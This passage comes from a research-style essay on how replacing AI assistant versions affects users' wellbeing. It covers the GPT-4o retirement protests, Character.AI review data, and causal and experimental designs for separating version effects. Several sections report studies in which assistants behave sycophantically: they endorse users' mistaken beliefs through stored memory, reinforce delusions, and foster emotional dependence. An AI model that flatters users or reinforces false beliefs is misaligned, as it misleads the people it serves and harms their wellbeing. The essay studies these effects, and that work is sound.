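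These results describe updates that had already upset people. Do and colleagues included an event only if users lost access altogether or the researchers found evidence of a negative reaction. Only four of the 30 events changed the underlying model while the companion stayed available. Most of the small changes in OpenAI's release notes would probably not have qualified.

Reactions look milder in broader samples. *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) reports that the average sentiment of comments fell by 0.044 after GPT-5's release, on a scale that normally runs from −1 to 1. Only about 500 comments, or 2.2% of those analysed, explicitly expressed disappointed expectations.

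### Character.AI reviews by app version

Researchers can use app reviews to compare many updates, including those that caused no protest. In *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, Munira and Manikonda (2026) matched 210,840 Google Play reviews of Character.AI, posted between May 2023 and September 2025, to the app version current when each was posted. They called a version a shock version if its average star rating differed from the previous version's by more than 0.3 in either direction.

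Ratings rose and fell from version to version, and the falls were often larger. About a quarter of all reviews gave one or two stars. Their complaints were about content filters, login failures, advertising, technical faults and worse conversations, and "bring back old c.ai" was among the most frequent phrases. Angry and sad language was only slightly more common in negative reviews of shock versions than in negative reviews of other versions. A smaller group of reviews mentioned loneliness, addiction or mental illness.

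"Shock" is a strong word for a change of this size. Munira and Manikonda set the threshold at 0.3 stars because that was about the average size of the change between versions, whether up or down. If such changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 42% of versions would count as shocks. Some of these shocks could be due to chance. With 50 reviews per version and a standard deviation of 1.5 stars, the average ratings of two equally good versions would differ by more than 0.3 stars about a third of the time. The paper describes no minimum number of reviews.

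An app version is also different from a model version. Character.AI can change the model on its servers without releasing a new app version, and a new app version may change only the login screen or the advertisements.

The reviews cannot show how an update affected any individual, because Munira and Manikonda did not follow the same people from one version to the next. Suppose 100 people would normally review a version and give it an average of 4 stars. If an update prompts 12 more people to leave one-star reviews, the average falls to 3.68, which is enough to count as a negative shock, even though none of the original 100 changed their minds and the other 12 may have disliked the app for months.

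### The end of GPT-4o and GPT-5.6

According to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it in August 2025, far longer than any default since. The Australian broadcaster SBS quoted a Reddit user who wrote, "I literally lost my only friend overnight with no warning."

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 381 accounts in the nine days around the change. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or friend, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Many also objected to losing the choice of model. Lai argues that losing that choice turned private grievances into a protest about rights, although the evidence is an association between kinds of wording in the posts.

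On ChatGPT's main Reddit forum, at least 406 of 1,332 complaints about GPT-5 in its first week (30.5%) involved emotional engagement such as therapy or companionship, according to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026). Such uses make up about 1.8% of ChatGPT use overall. People who use ChatGPT in these ways may have lost more than others from the change, or they may be more likely to post.

For some people, the change revealed an existing dependence. A participant interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) recalled the shock of August 2025 when describing "how dependent I am emotionally" on ChatGPT. Dependence scores on questionnaires could therefore rise just after a model disappears because people have noticed their dependence, and researchers might then blame the new model.

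OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, but the protest continued. Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and the end of March 2026. Posting peaked in August and again, at a higher level, around the final retirement in February, then gradually declined. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship with it, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, did the main sorting of posts into categories that Wu had defined.

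When OpenAI announced the retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and acknowledged that losing the model would "feel frustrating for some users". For every 100 million daily users, 0.1% is 100,000 people, many more than the accounts in Wu's collection. The figure also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, because it counts free users, who no longer had that option. If one user in twenty paid, the share among paying users would be 2%.

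An ordinary survey could miss a severe reaction to GPT-4o's retirement because so few users chose the model. A random sample of 2,000 users would include about two who chose it on a given day. Even if the retirement lowered those people's wellbeing by a full standard deviation, the average across all users would fall by only 0.001 SD. Researchers who want to study the reaction have to recruit attached users deliberately, preferably before a retirement.

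The notice for GPT-5.6 in November 2026 drew similar complaints. Blake reported users calling it "painful", and Qué! described protests on X about the loss of a favourite model. These are press reports of individual posts, so they don't show how common the feeling is. But GPT-5.6 Sol had been the default for only about two months, so people may object to losing a model even after less than a year with it. Researchers still have a little time to question its users before it leaves ChatGPT.

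### Separating loss, lower quality and annoyance

A person who calls a new model cold may miss the old one, may have noticed that the new one is worse, or may only be annoyed for a week. One person can have several of these reactions. The comments in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), written in Japanese and English after the switch to GPT-5, include both grief over a lost friend and complaints about poor reasoning.

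Each explanation predicts different results:

| Measurement | Loss of a familiar version | Worse new version | Brief annoyance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers randomly given the old or new version | No difference in wellbeing | Lower wellbeing with the new version | No difference in wellbeing |
| Ratings of answers by people who don't know which version wrote them | Little difference | Lower ratings for the new version | Little difference |
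| Weekly wellbeing of existing users for 12 weeks | Largest fall among the most attached, then gradual recovery | Lower for as long as they use the new version | Back to normal within a week or two |

New users are especially useful for comparison because they have no earlier version to miss. Researchers would need to measure existing users' attachment before the change, since people who are upset may later remember being closer to the old model than they were. Researchers would also need to ask about the past few days, rather than the past two weeks as the PHQ-9 does.

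When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, any relief users felt could have come from regaining either a familiar model or a better one, so it can't show whether the change of version itself affected them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT generations, more directly tested users' claims that the later models were colder, and its title indicates that empathy had not changed. If that is right, the complaints about lost empathy came from something other than a measurable drop in it, such as attachment or a change in style.

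Outside researchers can no longer repeat the comparison with the version of GPT-4o that people lost. Wu found that the API name for the ChatGPT version stopped working on 17 February 2026, and that OpenAI never released a dated snapshot of that version. The latest GPT-4o snapshot is from November 2024, well before the protests.

Users may also perceive a change when there has been none. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) found that in a Reddit community for people with AI companions, 22% of the discussions about models described a companion's personality drifting within the same version. Some of these users may have noticed an undocumented change, while others may have mistaken the normal variation between conversations for one. Researchers could measure the effect of expectation by telling some users about an update that never happened, though deceiving people who are attached to their assistant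 would be hard to justify.

### When an unpopular change helps

A user's dislike of a change is weak evidence that it harmed them. The sycophantic AI that Ibrahim and colleagues tested made people feel understood but left them less satisfied with their real-world interactions. Those people might well have protested if the researchers had replaced it, even with an AI that was better for them. Wu notes that OpenAI similarly presented GPT-5 as an improvement on GPT-4o in reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance".

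Half of the 30 disruptions that Do and colleagues compiled happened for safety or regulatory reasons. Character.AI, for instance, stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats after legal and regulatory pressure over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The ban distressed some of the young people who lost access. That distress is a harm, but it does not show they would have been better off if the chats had continued.

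Using AI less may also help. Zhao and colleagues found that it reduced loneliness, but 84% of their participants used AI mostly for productivity, and all had agreed to a temporary break. The result may therefore not apply to someone who permanently loses an AI companion. In the Character.AI study by Zhang and colleagues, less intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing. However, 108 of the 439 people who returned for the second survey had stopped using chatbots, and some may have stopped because their lives had already improved.

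A replacement could therefore cause a few attached users sharp distress for some weeks while bringing many others a small benefit that takes months to appear. A two-week follow-up would detect mainly the distress. Developers may be able to reduce that distress by warning users first, without keeping a harmful version. Do and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a warning that an immersive AI interaction was about to end reduced people's sense of loss, especially among the most attached. No one has tested whether a warning works as well for an assistant that someone has used every day for a year.

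## Which version caused a change that shows up months later?

The free ChatGPT user who started on 15 January 2026 had used five versions by 8 April. If this person was lonelier in April than in January, the cause could be any of the five, the changes between them, or something unrelated to ChatGPT. Data from ordinary users can rarely identify the cause, because almost everyone on the same plan gets the same versions on the same dates. To find out, researchers need people who used the versions in different orders for reasons unrelated to their wellbeing.

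### What "the effect of a version" means

A hypothetical user spends four weeks with each of three versions of an assistant, V1, V2 and V3, in that order. Compared with V1, each week of V2 lowers the user's score on a wellbeing scale by 0.10 points, and each week of V3 raises it by 0.05. Each change of version also lowers the score once, by 0.4 points. After twelve weeks, the user scores 1.0 point lower than someone who had V1 throughout: 4 × (−0.10) + 4 × 0.05 + 2 × (−0.4) = −1.0.

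How much of this did V2 cause? The answer depends on what would have happened otherwise:

| Alternative history | Final score | Effect of V2 |
|---|---|---|
| V1 stays until V3 comes out (8 weeks of V1, 4 of V3) | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| V3 comes out early and replaces V1 (4 weeks of V1, 8 of V3) | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| V2 lasts four weeks longer and V3 follows a month late (16 weeks in all) | −1.4 | −0.4 for the extra month |

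A developer needs one of the first two numbers to decide whether to skip a release. The last number is for deciding whether to leave a release in place for another month. It is smaller because the user goes through both switches whether or not the release stays the extra month.

Statisticians handle such questions with potential outcomes, the results a person would have under each possible treatment. Only one of these results ever happens. *Panel Experiments and Dynamic Causal Effects* (Bojinov, Rambachan and Shephard, 2020) defines a person's potential outcome at time *t* as *Y*(*w*₁, …, *w*ₜ), where *w*₁ to *w*ₜ are all the treatments up to that time. The paper traces this idea to work by the epidemiologist James Robins in 1986. For an assistant, the list of treatments is the exposure history, and a causal effect is the difference between a person's outcomes under two such lists.

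The number of possible effects grows very quickly. If people could have any of three versions in each of twelve weeks, there would be 3¹² = 531,441 possible histories. With only two treatments, *Principled analysis of crossover designs* (2025) counts 2ᵀ − 1 different effects of the current treatment over *T* periods, one for each sequence of treatments that could have come before it. For twelve weeks, the total is 4,095. Bojinov and colleagues narrow the question by changing only the most recent part of a person's history. In the example, this could mean keeping the first four weeks on V1 and comparing different sequences of versions over the last eight.

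Their definition also requires that future treatments do not affect present outcomes. An announcement can break this rule. Some users of GPT-4o, for example, were probably upset about its retirement before it happened. Researchers can deal with this by recording the announcement and the retirement as separate events in the exposure history.

### Carryover in people and in stored memory

Carryover is an effect of an earlier version that persists after the user moves to a later one. *Principled analysis of crossover designs* isolates it by comparing two histories that differ only in the treatment a given number of periods ago. In the three-version example, carryover is complete, since the 0.4-point loss V2 caused in weeks 5 to 8 fully remains in week 12.

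An earlier version's effects can carry over through the user, who may have got out of the habit of calling a friend, and through the assistant's memory. ChatGPT has saved details about users since April 2024 and drawn on their wider chat history since April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process designed for use over several years now combines information from many conversations. An account's memory can therefore contain details from conversations with GPT-4o months after that model left the app. Switching memory off does not necessarily end this influence. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that past chats remain, and that ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user switches memory on again.

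A new model can also pick up an older model's habits from records of earlier conversations. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, switched models partway through a series of linked tasks, such as shopping for items that had to fit earlier purchases. The new model received the full record of its predecessor's work and tended to adopt the same methods. A small model that normally used short product searches wrote more detailed ones after inheriting a larger model's record. The larger model less often mentioned checking its work after inheriting the small model's record. Replacing the full record with a summary weakened this effect.

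Warmth or flattery may not carry over the way shopping habits do. ChatGPT's memory is also closer to a summary than a full record, which suggests a weaker effect. But when someone continues an old conversation after the version changes, the new model has the old model's actual replies to work from.

The evidence on sycophancy is more direct. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested assistants whose memory included earlier conversations about a user's mistaken belief. With one memory system, Zep, later answers to moral questions were sycophantic 24.8% of the time if the earlier assistant had supported the mistake, and 15.7% if it had pushed back. The effect of the earlier assistant's tone differed between memory systems. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that a belief can influence a later answer even if the user doesn't repeat it, because the memory system can put it back into the model's input.

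No one knows how often this happens in everyday use. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models by giving them stored memories of a user's beliefs or background, then asking questions that called for an objective answer. The median model failed 97% of these sycophancy tests. The researchers had searched for the combinations of memories and questions most likely to cause failures, so the figure doesn't show how often models fail in ordinary conversations.

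If V2 was sycophantic, V3 may be more sycophantic with V2's former users than with newcomers. Four weeks of V3 would then be a different treatment for the two groups, even though the weights and instructions are identical.

### Why a simultaneous switch hides the cause

Suppose every user of the imaginary assistant has four weeks of each version, and researchers see only that the average score has fallen by 1.0. They have one number and at least three unknowns: the weekly effects of V2 and V3 and the cost of a switch. All of these explanations fit equally well:

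| Explanation | V2, per week | V3, per week | Each switch | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true one | −0.10 | +0.05 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Only V3 did harm | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Only V2 did harm | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the switches did harm | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| The assistant had no effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |

V3 is the only version that improves on V1. Someone who attributes the whole result to the version in use at the end will wrongly conclude that V3 lowers wellbeing by 0.25 points a week. Surveying a million users instead of a thousand would measure the −1.0 more precisely, but all five explanations would still fit.

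Weekly questionnaires help a little, because they would show a sudden drop at each switch, a gradual decline during V2 and a gradual recovery during V3. If nothing else affected wellbeing, researchers could estimate all three effects from this pattern. But a recovery of 0.05 points a week could also come from lighter evenings in spring. When everyone switches together, each week's change in the average combines the effect of the version with everything else that happened that week.

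Comparing people with themselves is not enough either. In the example, the average weekly score is 0 during V1 and −1.08 during V3, so comparing the two averages makes V3 look harmful, even though scores rose throughout V3 after the initial drop. Bojinov and colleagues show that standard regressions that make this kind of comparison by giving each person their own baseline are biased if earlier treatments have lasting effects and one period's treatment helps predict the next. Both conditions are likely with assistants, since a version usually stays in place for weeks.

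*Large Language Lovers* (2026) used a more careful before-and-after method, an interrupted time series, to study a Reddit community for people with AI companions. It estimated whether the mood and topics of posts changed abruptly when OpenAI released GPT-5, and whether they followed a different trend afterwards. This method can detect a change around the release date, but it can't separate the effects of GPT-5's qualities from the effects of losing GPT-4o or the publicity around the launch.

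*Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* warns that a time series from a single group is rarely easy to interpret, partly because a well-publicised incident often leads to several reforms at once. The same problem arises with data on AI assistants. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found ChatGPT-5 less sycophantic and less likely to reinforce delusions than ChatGPT-4o, and notes that the change followed a period of public backlash and lawsuits. News that leads a developer to change its model could also make users more wary of the model, or worry users who depend on it.

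In February 2026, ChatGPT's change to a more measured tone, the removal of GPT-4o and Valentine's Day all fell within five days. If a survey had found a rise in loneliness that week, the rise would have had at least three plausible causes.

People who join at different times have used different sets of versions. Someone who joined on 10 February used one version for three weeks that someone who joined on 3 March missed. But by 8 April, the earlier joiner had also used ChatGPT for three weeks longer. Surveying both people after eight weeks of use would remove that difference, but the surveys would fall at different times of year. People who sign up in February may also differ from those who sign up in March.

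All of this assumes researchers know when a version changed, but they often don't. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that behaviour under the same model names in OpenAI's API changed dramatically between mid-August and early October 2025. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports a similar change in the chatbot of Mistral, a French AI company, after Mistral moved the test account to a new interface during a daily test in September 2026. The chatbot's average rating of presidential actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50, its stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92, and its comments became almost three times as long. The main visible sign was a renamed menu option, and an outsider could not tell whether Mistral had changed the model, its instructions or both.

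### Four groups with different histories

Now suppose researchers can randomly assign people to different histories with the imaginary assistant:

| Group | History over 12 weeks | Final score relative to A |
|---|---|---|
| A | V1 throughout | 0 |
| B | 4 weeks of V1, then 8 of V2 | −1.2 |
| C | 4 weeks each of V1, V2 and V3 | −1.0 |
| D | 8 weeks of V1, then 4 of V2 | −0.8 |

Season and news affect all four groups alike, so they cancel out of the comparisons. The researchers can then recover each effect in turn:

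- B and D both switched once, from V1 to V2, but B had four more weeks of V2. B's score is 0.4 lower, so V2 costs 0.10 points a week.
- D's four weeks of V2 account for −0.4 of its −0.8. The remaining −0.4 is the cost of one switch.
- C's four weeks of V2 and two switches add up to −1.2. C finished at −1.0, so its four weeks of V3 added 0.2, or 0.05 a week.

With real people, the estimate of V3's effect would be much less precise than the estimate of V2's. V2's weekly effect is (B − D)/4, where each letter stands for a group's average score. V3's is (A + B + C − 3D)/4, which combines the sampling errors of all four groups and counts D's error three times. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, about 400 people in each group give an 80% chance of detecting V2's effect. V3's effect is half as large, and the same chance of detecting it would require about 9,400 people in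 each group.

The calculation also depends on several assumptions, including random assignment. If people chose when to switch, those most attached to V1 might delay switching and end up in group D. Lonely or distressed people may also use chatbots more, which would make the versions they favour look harmful.

Another assumption is that weekly effects are constant and add up. Kirk and colleagues found that the appeal of their warmer chatbots faded over a month, so a version's first week may have a larger effect than its fourth. The assumption could also fail if V3 remembers what people told V2 and responds differently as a result.

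The least realistic assumption is probably that every switch between models is equally disruptive. Someone who has used a model for a year may find it harder to lose than someone who has used it for four weeks. Even the effect on the models' own performance depends on which model comes first. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested this by changing models partway through a conversation about a written passage. Switching from GPT-5-nano to DeepSeek-v3.2 lowered answer scores by about 0.04, while switching from Gemini-3 to GPT-5-nano raised them by about 0.04. Switching between GPT-5 models made almost no difference.

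If some switches between versions lower wellbeing more than others, a helpful version can appear harmful. Suppose the switch from V2 to V3 itself lowers wellbeing by 0.8 points instead of 0.4. Group C then finishes at −1.4, and the same steps give V3 an effect of −0.05 points a week, even though V3 is helpful. Group C would also finish at −1.4 if every switch lowered wellbeing by 0.4 points but V2's stored memories caused V3 to lower wellbeing by 0.05 points a week. The estimate would then be right for people who came from V2 and wrong for newcomers.

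The four groups provide only three differences to estimate three unknowns, so they can't also test the assumptions. A fifth group that moved directly from V1 to V3 after four weeks would reveal the error. The mistaken estimates imply that this group would finish at −0.8, but in both cases it would finish at 0.0. Weekly scores could then distinguish the two explanations, because scores drop suddenly if switching is disruptive and decline gradually if a version is harmful.

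### Weighting past exposure by its age

Researchers in other fields have developed models for exposures that change over time. A distributed-lag model gives each past period its own coefficient. For an assistant, it might be:

score now = baseline + *b*₀ × exposure this week + *b*₁ × exposure last week + *b*₂ × exposure two weeks ago + …

*Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* (2019) uses a model of this type for treatments that reach different groups at different times. Its example of long carryover is advertising, which typically affects sales for six to nine months. Researchers have to decide how far back to look. *Always-On Experimentation* (2026) assumes that carryover lasts a fixed number of periods. A model with a four-week limit would miss any harm that starts later.

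Weighted cumulative exposure models replace the separate coefficients with a smooth curve estimated from the data. *The weighted cumulative exposure method and its application to pharmacoepidemiology* (Kelly, Salter and Pratt, 2023) reviews their use in studies of medicines. In 10 of the 11 studies that made the comparison, the flexible curve fitted the data better than conventional measures such as current use. The curves can have very different shapes. Among people with rheumatoid arthritis, doses of glucocorticoids, which are anti-inflammatory drugs, were associated with infections up to two and a half years later. For the cancer drug bevacizumab, *Impact of time-varying cumulative bevacizumab exposures on survival* found that only doses from the last two to three weeks mattered much. *Time-varying associations between an exposure history and a subsequent health outcome* extends the method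 to outcomes measured repeatedly, as a wellbeing score would be.

These models work well for one drug in varying doses, but people who use an assistant keep moving to new versions, which is more like switching drugs. Kelly and colleagues note that the standard software can't account for drug switching. Giving each of five versions its own coefficient for each of twelve weeks would mean estimating 60 coefficients.

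When everyone switches versions together, researchers can't separate the effect of a version from the effect of how long ago people used it, even with more data. On 8 April 2026, every free user who had used the version that OpenAI released on 10 February had done so five to eight weeks earlier. A large coefficient for those weeks could mean that the version was harmful, or that any version takes five to eight weeks to have its full effect. Measuring again in May would change the time since exposure, but also the season. Researchers could score every version on one trait, such as sycophancy, and treat the score as the dose. They would then have a single exposure to weight, but they would have to assume that no other difference between the versions mattered.

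### When last month's distress affects this month's use

If distressed people use a chatbot more, and using it changes how distressed they are, ordinary statistical adjustment fails. Researchers who ignore distress may attribute its effects to the chatbot, while those who adjust for it remove whatever part of the chatbot's effect comes through changes in distress. *Making fair comparisons in pregnancy medication safety studies* describes the same "double bind" with antidepressants, because depression affects who takes the drugs and the drugs affect later depression.

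*Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) introduced marginal structural models to address this problem. Such a model describes what the average outcome would be if everyone had a given exposure history. It is often a sum with a separate effect for the treatment in each period, as in *Addressing missing data in the estimation of time‐varying treatments*. The four-group calculation above has a similar form. But most people's histories are not random, so researchers weight each person by one divided by the probability of the exposure they had, given their past, which gives more weight to people whose histories are unusual for their circumstances.

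*Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* (Shinozaki and Suzuki, 2020) illustrates this with an invented cohort of 15,000 people. We can recast the example so that the exposure is heavy chatbot use in each of two months, some people are distressed after the first month, and the outcome is loneliness at the end. Among people who were not heavy users in the first month, 90% of the distressed became heavy users in the second, compared with 20% of the others.

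To estimate loneliness without any heavy use, the analysis looks at people who were not heavy users in either month. Only one in ten of the distressed held back in the second month, so each of these 630 people counts as ten. Four in five of the others held back, so each of these 3,360 people counts as 1.25. The two groups now stand for 6,300 and 4,200 people. In the first group 90% are lonely and in the second 30%, which gives a weighted average of 66%. The same procedure gives 48% for heavy use in both months. The method of analysis completely changes the conclusion:

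| Analysis | Lonely with no heavy use | Lonely with heavy use in both months | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring distress | 39% | 51% | 12 points more loneliness |
| Ordinary adjustment for distress | 59% | 59% | None |
| Weighting | 66% | 48% | 18 points less loneliness |

Only weighting recovers the effect that Shinozaki and Suzuki built into the data. Because the numbers are invented, they are not evidence that chatbots reduce loneliness. With different numbers, ordinary adjustment could just as easily hide a harm.

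The same reversal has happened with real patients. *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine* (Hernán, Brumback and Robins, 2000) analysed 2,178 men with HIV. The men's immune-cell counts predicted both who started taking zidovudine and who died, and the drug affected later counts. The death rate among men taking the drug was 3.6 times the rate among the others. After adjustment for their health at the start of the study, the ratio was 2.3. With weighting, it was 0.7, which suggests that the drug saved lives.

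To get this result, Hernán and colleagues had to assume that they had measured everything that affected both treatment and survival, which they describe as untestable. This assumption would be harder to defend for chatbots, because monthly surveys would miss many events, such as breakups, that affect both loneliness and chatbot use.

Weighting also requires that everyone has some chance of each exposure. This may hold for the amount of use, since people with similar levels of distress use assistants to different degrees. It fails for versions, because once OpenAI has moved all free users to a new default, none are left on the old one to weight. Paying users who could choose between GPT-4o and its successors are an exception, but researchers would need to know how attached each person was to GPT-4o at the time of the choice.

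### Teachers, pupils and effects that fade

Schools have a similar problem, because pupils get a new teacher each year and a test score may reflect the work of several. Value-added models try to estimate how much each teacher contributed. *Models for Value-Added Modeling of Teacher Effects* (McCaffrey, Lockwood and colleagues, 2004) treats a pupil's score as the current teacher's effect plus the effect of each earlier teacher multiplied by a persistence parameter, along with terms for the school and the pupil. A persistence of 1 means the earlier teacher's effect lasts in full, and 0 means it has gone. If a pupil had several teachers in one year, the model weights each by their share of the teaching. An analyst could weight versions of an assistant by their share of a user's messages in the same way.

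In data on 678 pupils from five schools, McCaffrey and colleagues estimated persistence between 0.1 and 0.3, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out zero. Full persistence, which earlier models had assumed, fitted the data much worse. *The Persistence of School-Level Value-Added* also found full persistence doubtful and reported that persistence differed greatly between academic subjects. An assistant's effects on loneliness and dependence might likewise fade at different speeds.

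Analysts who misjudge how long one version's effects last can attribute the fading of those effects to another version. Suppose that only 30% of V2's harm remains after group C has spent four weeks with V3, so the group finishes at −0.72 instead of −1.0. An analyst who assumes that V2's harm lasts in full will mistake recovery from V2 for a benefit of V3 and conclude that V3 adds 0.12 points a week, more than twice its real effect.

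Value-added models can separate the effects of different teachers because pupils who share a class this year may have had different teachers last year. To test what happens without this mixing, McCaffrey and colleagues simulated two schools, one of which had more fast learners. When no pupils changed schools, the estimated teacher effects had a correlation of 0.79 with the share of fast learners in a class, so the estimates partly reflected which pupils a teacher had. Letting one pupil change schools did not solve the problem.

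When an assistant switches all its users to a new model at once, researchers can't tell the model's effect on wellbeing from the effects of other things that changed at the same time. Since August 2026, two groups of ChatGPT users can be compared over the same period, because free and Go users have Luna as their everyday model while Plus and Pro users have Sol. Differences in wellbeing between the groups could come from the models, but also from income or from the reasons people subscribe.

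People who start or cancel a subscription move between the models, but they choose when to do so. Researchers can partly check whether this choice matters by comparing free users who later subscribe with those who don't, since a model that someone will first use next month can't have affected their loneliness this month. If the future subscribers are already lonelier, a later difference in loneliness between Sol and Luna users comes at least partly from who chose to subscribe.

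## Which experiments work when the product keeps changing?

Random assignment solves the problem of people choosing their own model, but it doesn't stop the models from changing. Outside researchers can avoid the changes by running a fixed model on their own chat page. To run an experiment in the ordinary app, they need the developer's help, because the developer controls which version each user gets.

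The number of participants limits how many versions an experiment can compare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 SD between two groups, researchers need about 400 people in each. For 0.10 SD they need about 1,600.

### Freezing the assistant

The simplest design keeps the assistant the same throughout the study. Kirk and colleagues did this with an open-weight Llama model, and Ibrahim and colleagues did it with a dated snapshot of GPT-4o. Both teams randomly assigned people to variants of one model. If the groups differ at the end, the likely cause is the difference between the variants, since nothing else about the chatbot changed. No company can retire an open-weight model, so a team can keep a copy and run it for two years if it has the money.

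By the time a trial's results are published, the product it tested may no longer be in use. *Methodological Challenges in Randomized Controlled Trials on Smartphone-Based Treatment in Psychiatry* (Tønning, Kessing and colleagues, 2019) cites an Australian study of publicly funded clinical trials in which the median time from funding to the main publication was 7.1 years. Chatbot trials can be much quicker, but even a two-year project would outlast the 2025 Claude snapshots, which stayed available for twelve to fifteen months.

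Long trials are feasible. Of the 27 smartphone trials that Tønning and colleagues reviewed, 11 ran the treatment for at least 12 weeks, including one that ran it for a year. But only one of the 27 reported any information about technological updates, so readers of the others can't tell whether the app changed during the trial.

Freezing an assistant also preserves its faults. *Trials of Intervention Principles* raises this objection and argues for testing the principle behind an intervention instead of one version of it. If a team discovers in week three that its chatbot responds badly to people who mention suicide, it can hardly leave the fault in place for nine more weeks. Pisani, Wyman and colleagues (2016) point out in *Human Subjects Protection and Technology in Prevention Science* that data from connected devices could reveal bad reactions during a trial instead of after it, though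 with more false alarms. A team could state in advance which faults would justify an update, then update every group on the same day. The groups would remain comparable, but the trial would then test two versions in sequence.

Participants also use other products besides the frozen chatbot. Bonten, Rauwerdink and colleagues (2020), in *Online Guide for Electronic Health Evaluation Approaches*, warn that a control group is easily contaminated, meaning that people in it use some other digital product. In a chatbot trial, people given a cold, formal model might go to ChatGPT for company, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Researchers can ask about outside use or block it, as Zhao and colleagues did with a browser extension. They shouldn't exclude people who report outside use, because the remaining groups would no longer be comparable.

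### Holding some users back

In a holdback, the developer randomly keeps some users on the old version while everyone else moves to the new one. The test runs in the real app, with its memory, router and instructions, so the result applies to ordinary use.

Large online platforms already run experiments of this length. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms. Experiments on these platforms typically last between three days and three months, but at least seven platforms have tested some individual features for three months or more.

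Some of the results changed direction over time. Facebook stopped using several quality signals, including one against clickbait, to rank posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the holdout group after three months.

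The workshop's participants considered such reversals rare, but more common in some cases, including changes to content quality. The outcomes were activity and revenue, not wellbeing. People could plausibly enjoy an assistant's flattery at first and tire of it later, as with clickbait, but that is a guess.

Platforms keep holdbacks, which are random groups of users who don't receive certain changes, to measure the combined effect of many changes over the longer term. Researchers can sometimes use an existing holdback to measure a new outcome. Facebook, for example, has shown no adverts to a random 0.5% of its users since 2013. In 2022, researchers surveyed more than 53,000 people with and without adverts and found no significant difference in how much they valued Facebook. Collis writes in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that the team "stumbled upon" the experiment. An AI developer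 with a similar group could send it a loneliness questionnaire.

OpenAI generally keeps a replaced model in ChatGPT for 90 days, which is just long enough for a twelve-week (84-day) holdback. During that time, it could make the old model the default for a few thousand randomly chosen people, instead of only leaving it in a menu for paying users.

Sigerson and colleagues list engineering work, maintenance and users missing out on a better experience among the drawbacks of long experiments. It would be wrong to withhold some improvements to an assistant. For example, few people would defend keeping users in crisis on the model that preceded the October 2025 distress update. The developer could give safety fixes to everyone and withhold only the rest of a release from the control group.

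A less obvious problem with a long holdback is that the other group's model keeps changing. Suppose OpenAI had held back a random group on GPT-5.3 Instant from 5 May 2026. Over the next twelve weeks, everyone else would have had GPT-5.5 Instant as released, then with the style change of 28 May, then with the changes to advice and follow-up of 24 June. The difference between the groups on 28 July would be the combined effect of three versions. Sigerson and colleagues call this a cumulative holdback, and they list isolating the effect of each refinement as an unsolved problem.

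Holding back a second group would help. Group A stays on GPT-5.3 Instant. Group B moves to GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May, and OpenAI keeps it on that original version when the style changes on 28 May. By the end of July, each group has spent twelve weeks on a single version, and comparing the two gives the effect of the original GPT-5.5 Instant relative to GPT-5.3 Instant. If the developer repeated this at every documented change, about once every 32 days, it would have two or three holdback groups at any time.

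People in a holdback can also switch to the new version through a second account or a subscription. If a fifth of them do, a true difference of 0.10 SD shrinks to 0.08, and the experiment needs about 2,500 people per group instead of 1,600. Those who switch are probably the people who like the old version least, so dropping them from the analysis would make the old version look better than it is. Unlike people who see no adverts on Facebook, those who stay may resent missing a model they have read about in the news.

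When an experiment updates some existing users and holds others back, only the updated group goes through a change of version. The comparison therefore includes the effect of the transition, and including it is useful when deciding whether to update current users. Randomly assigning newcomers to the old or new version excludes that effect. If newcomers and existing users otherwise respond alike, the difference between the two experiments' results estimates the transition effect.

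### Spreading a release over time

In a staggered rollout, everyone eventually gets the new version, but on different, randomly assigned dates. Health researchers call one form of this a stepped-wedge design. Staggering the rollout avoids permanently withholding an improvement, and it suits developers, who often release gradually anyway.

Its main strength is that it separates time since the switch from the calendar date. In February 2026, Valentine's Day fell within days of two changes to ChatGPT. If researchers had assigned switching dates at random, they could have checked whether loneliness rose in every group shortly after that group switched. If it did, Valentine's Day would be a poor explanation. Publicity is harder to rule out because people still waiting to switch hear about a launch on the same day as everyone else.

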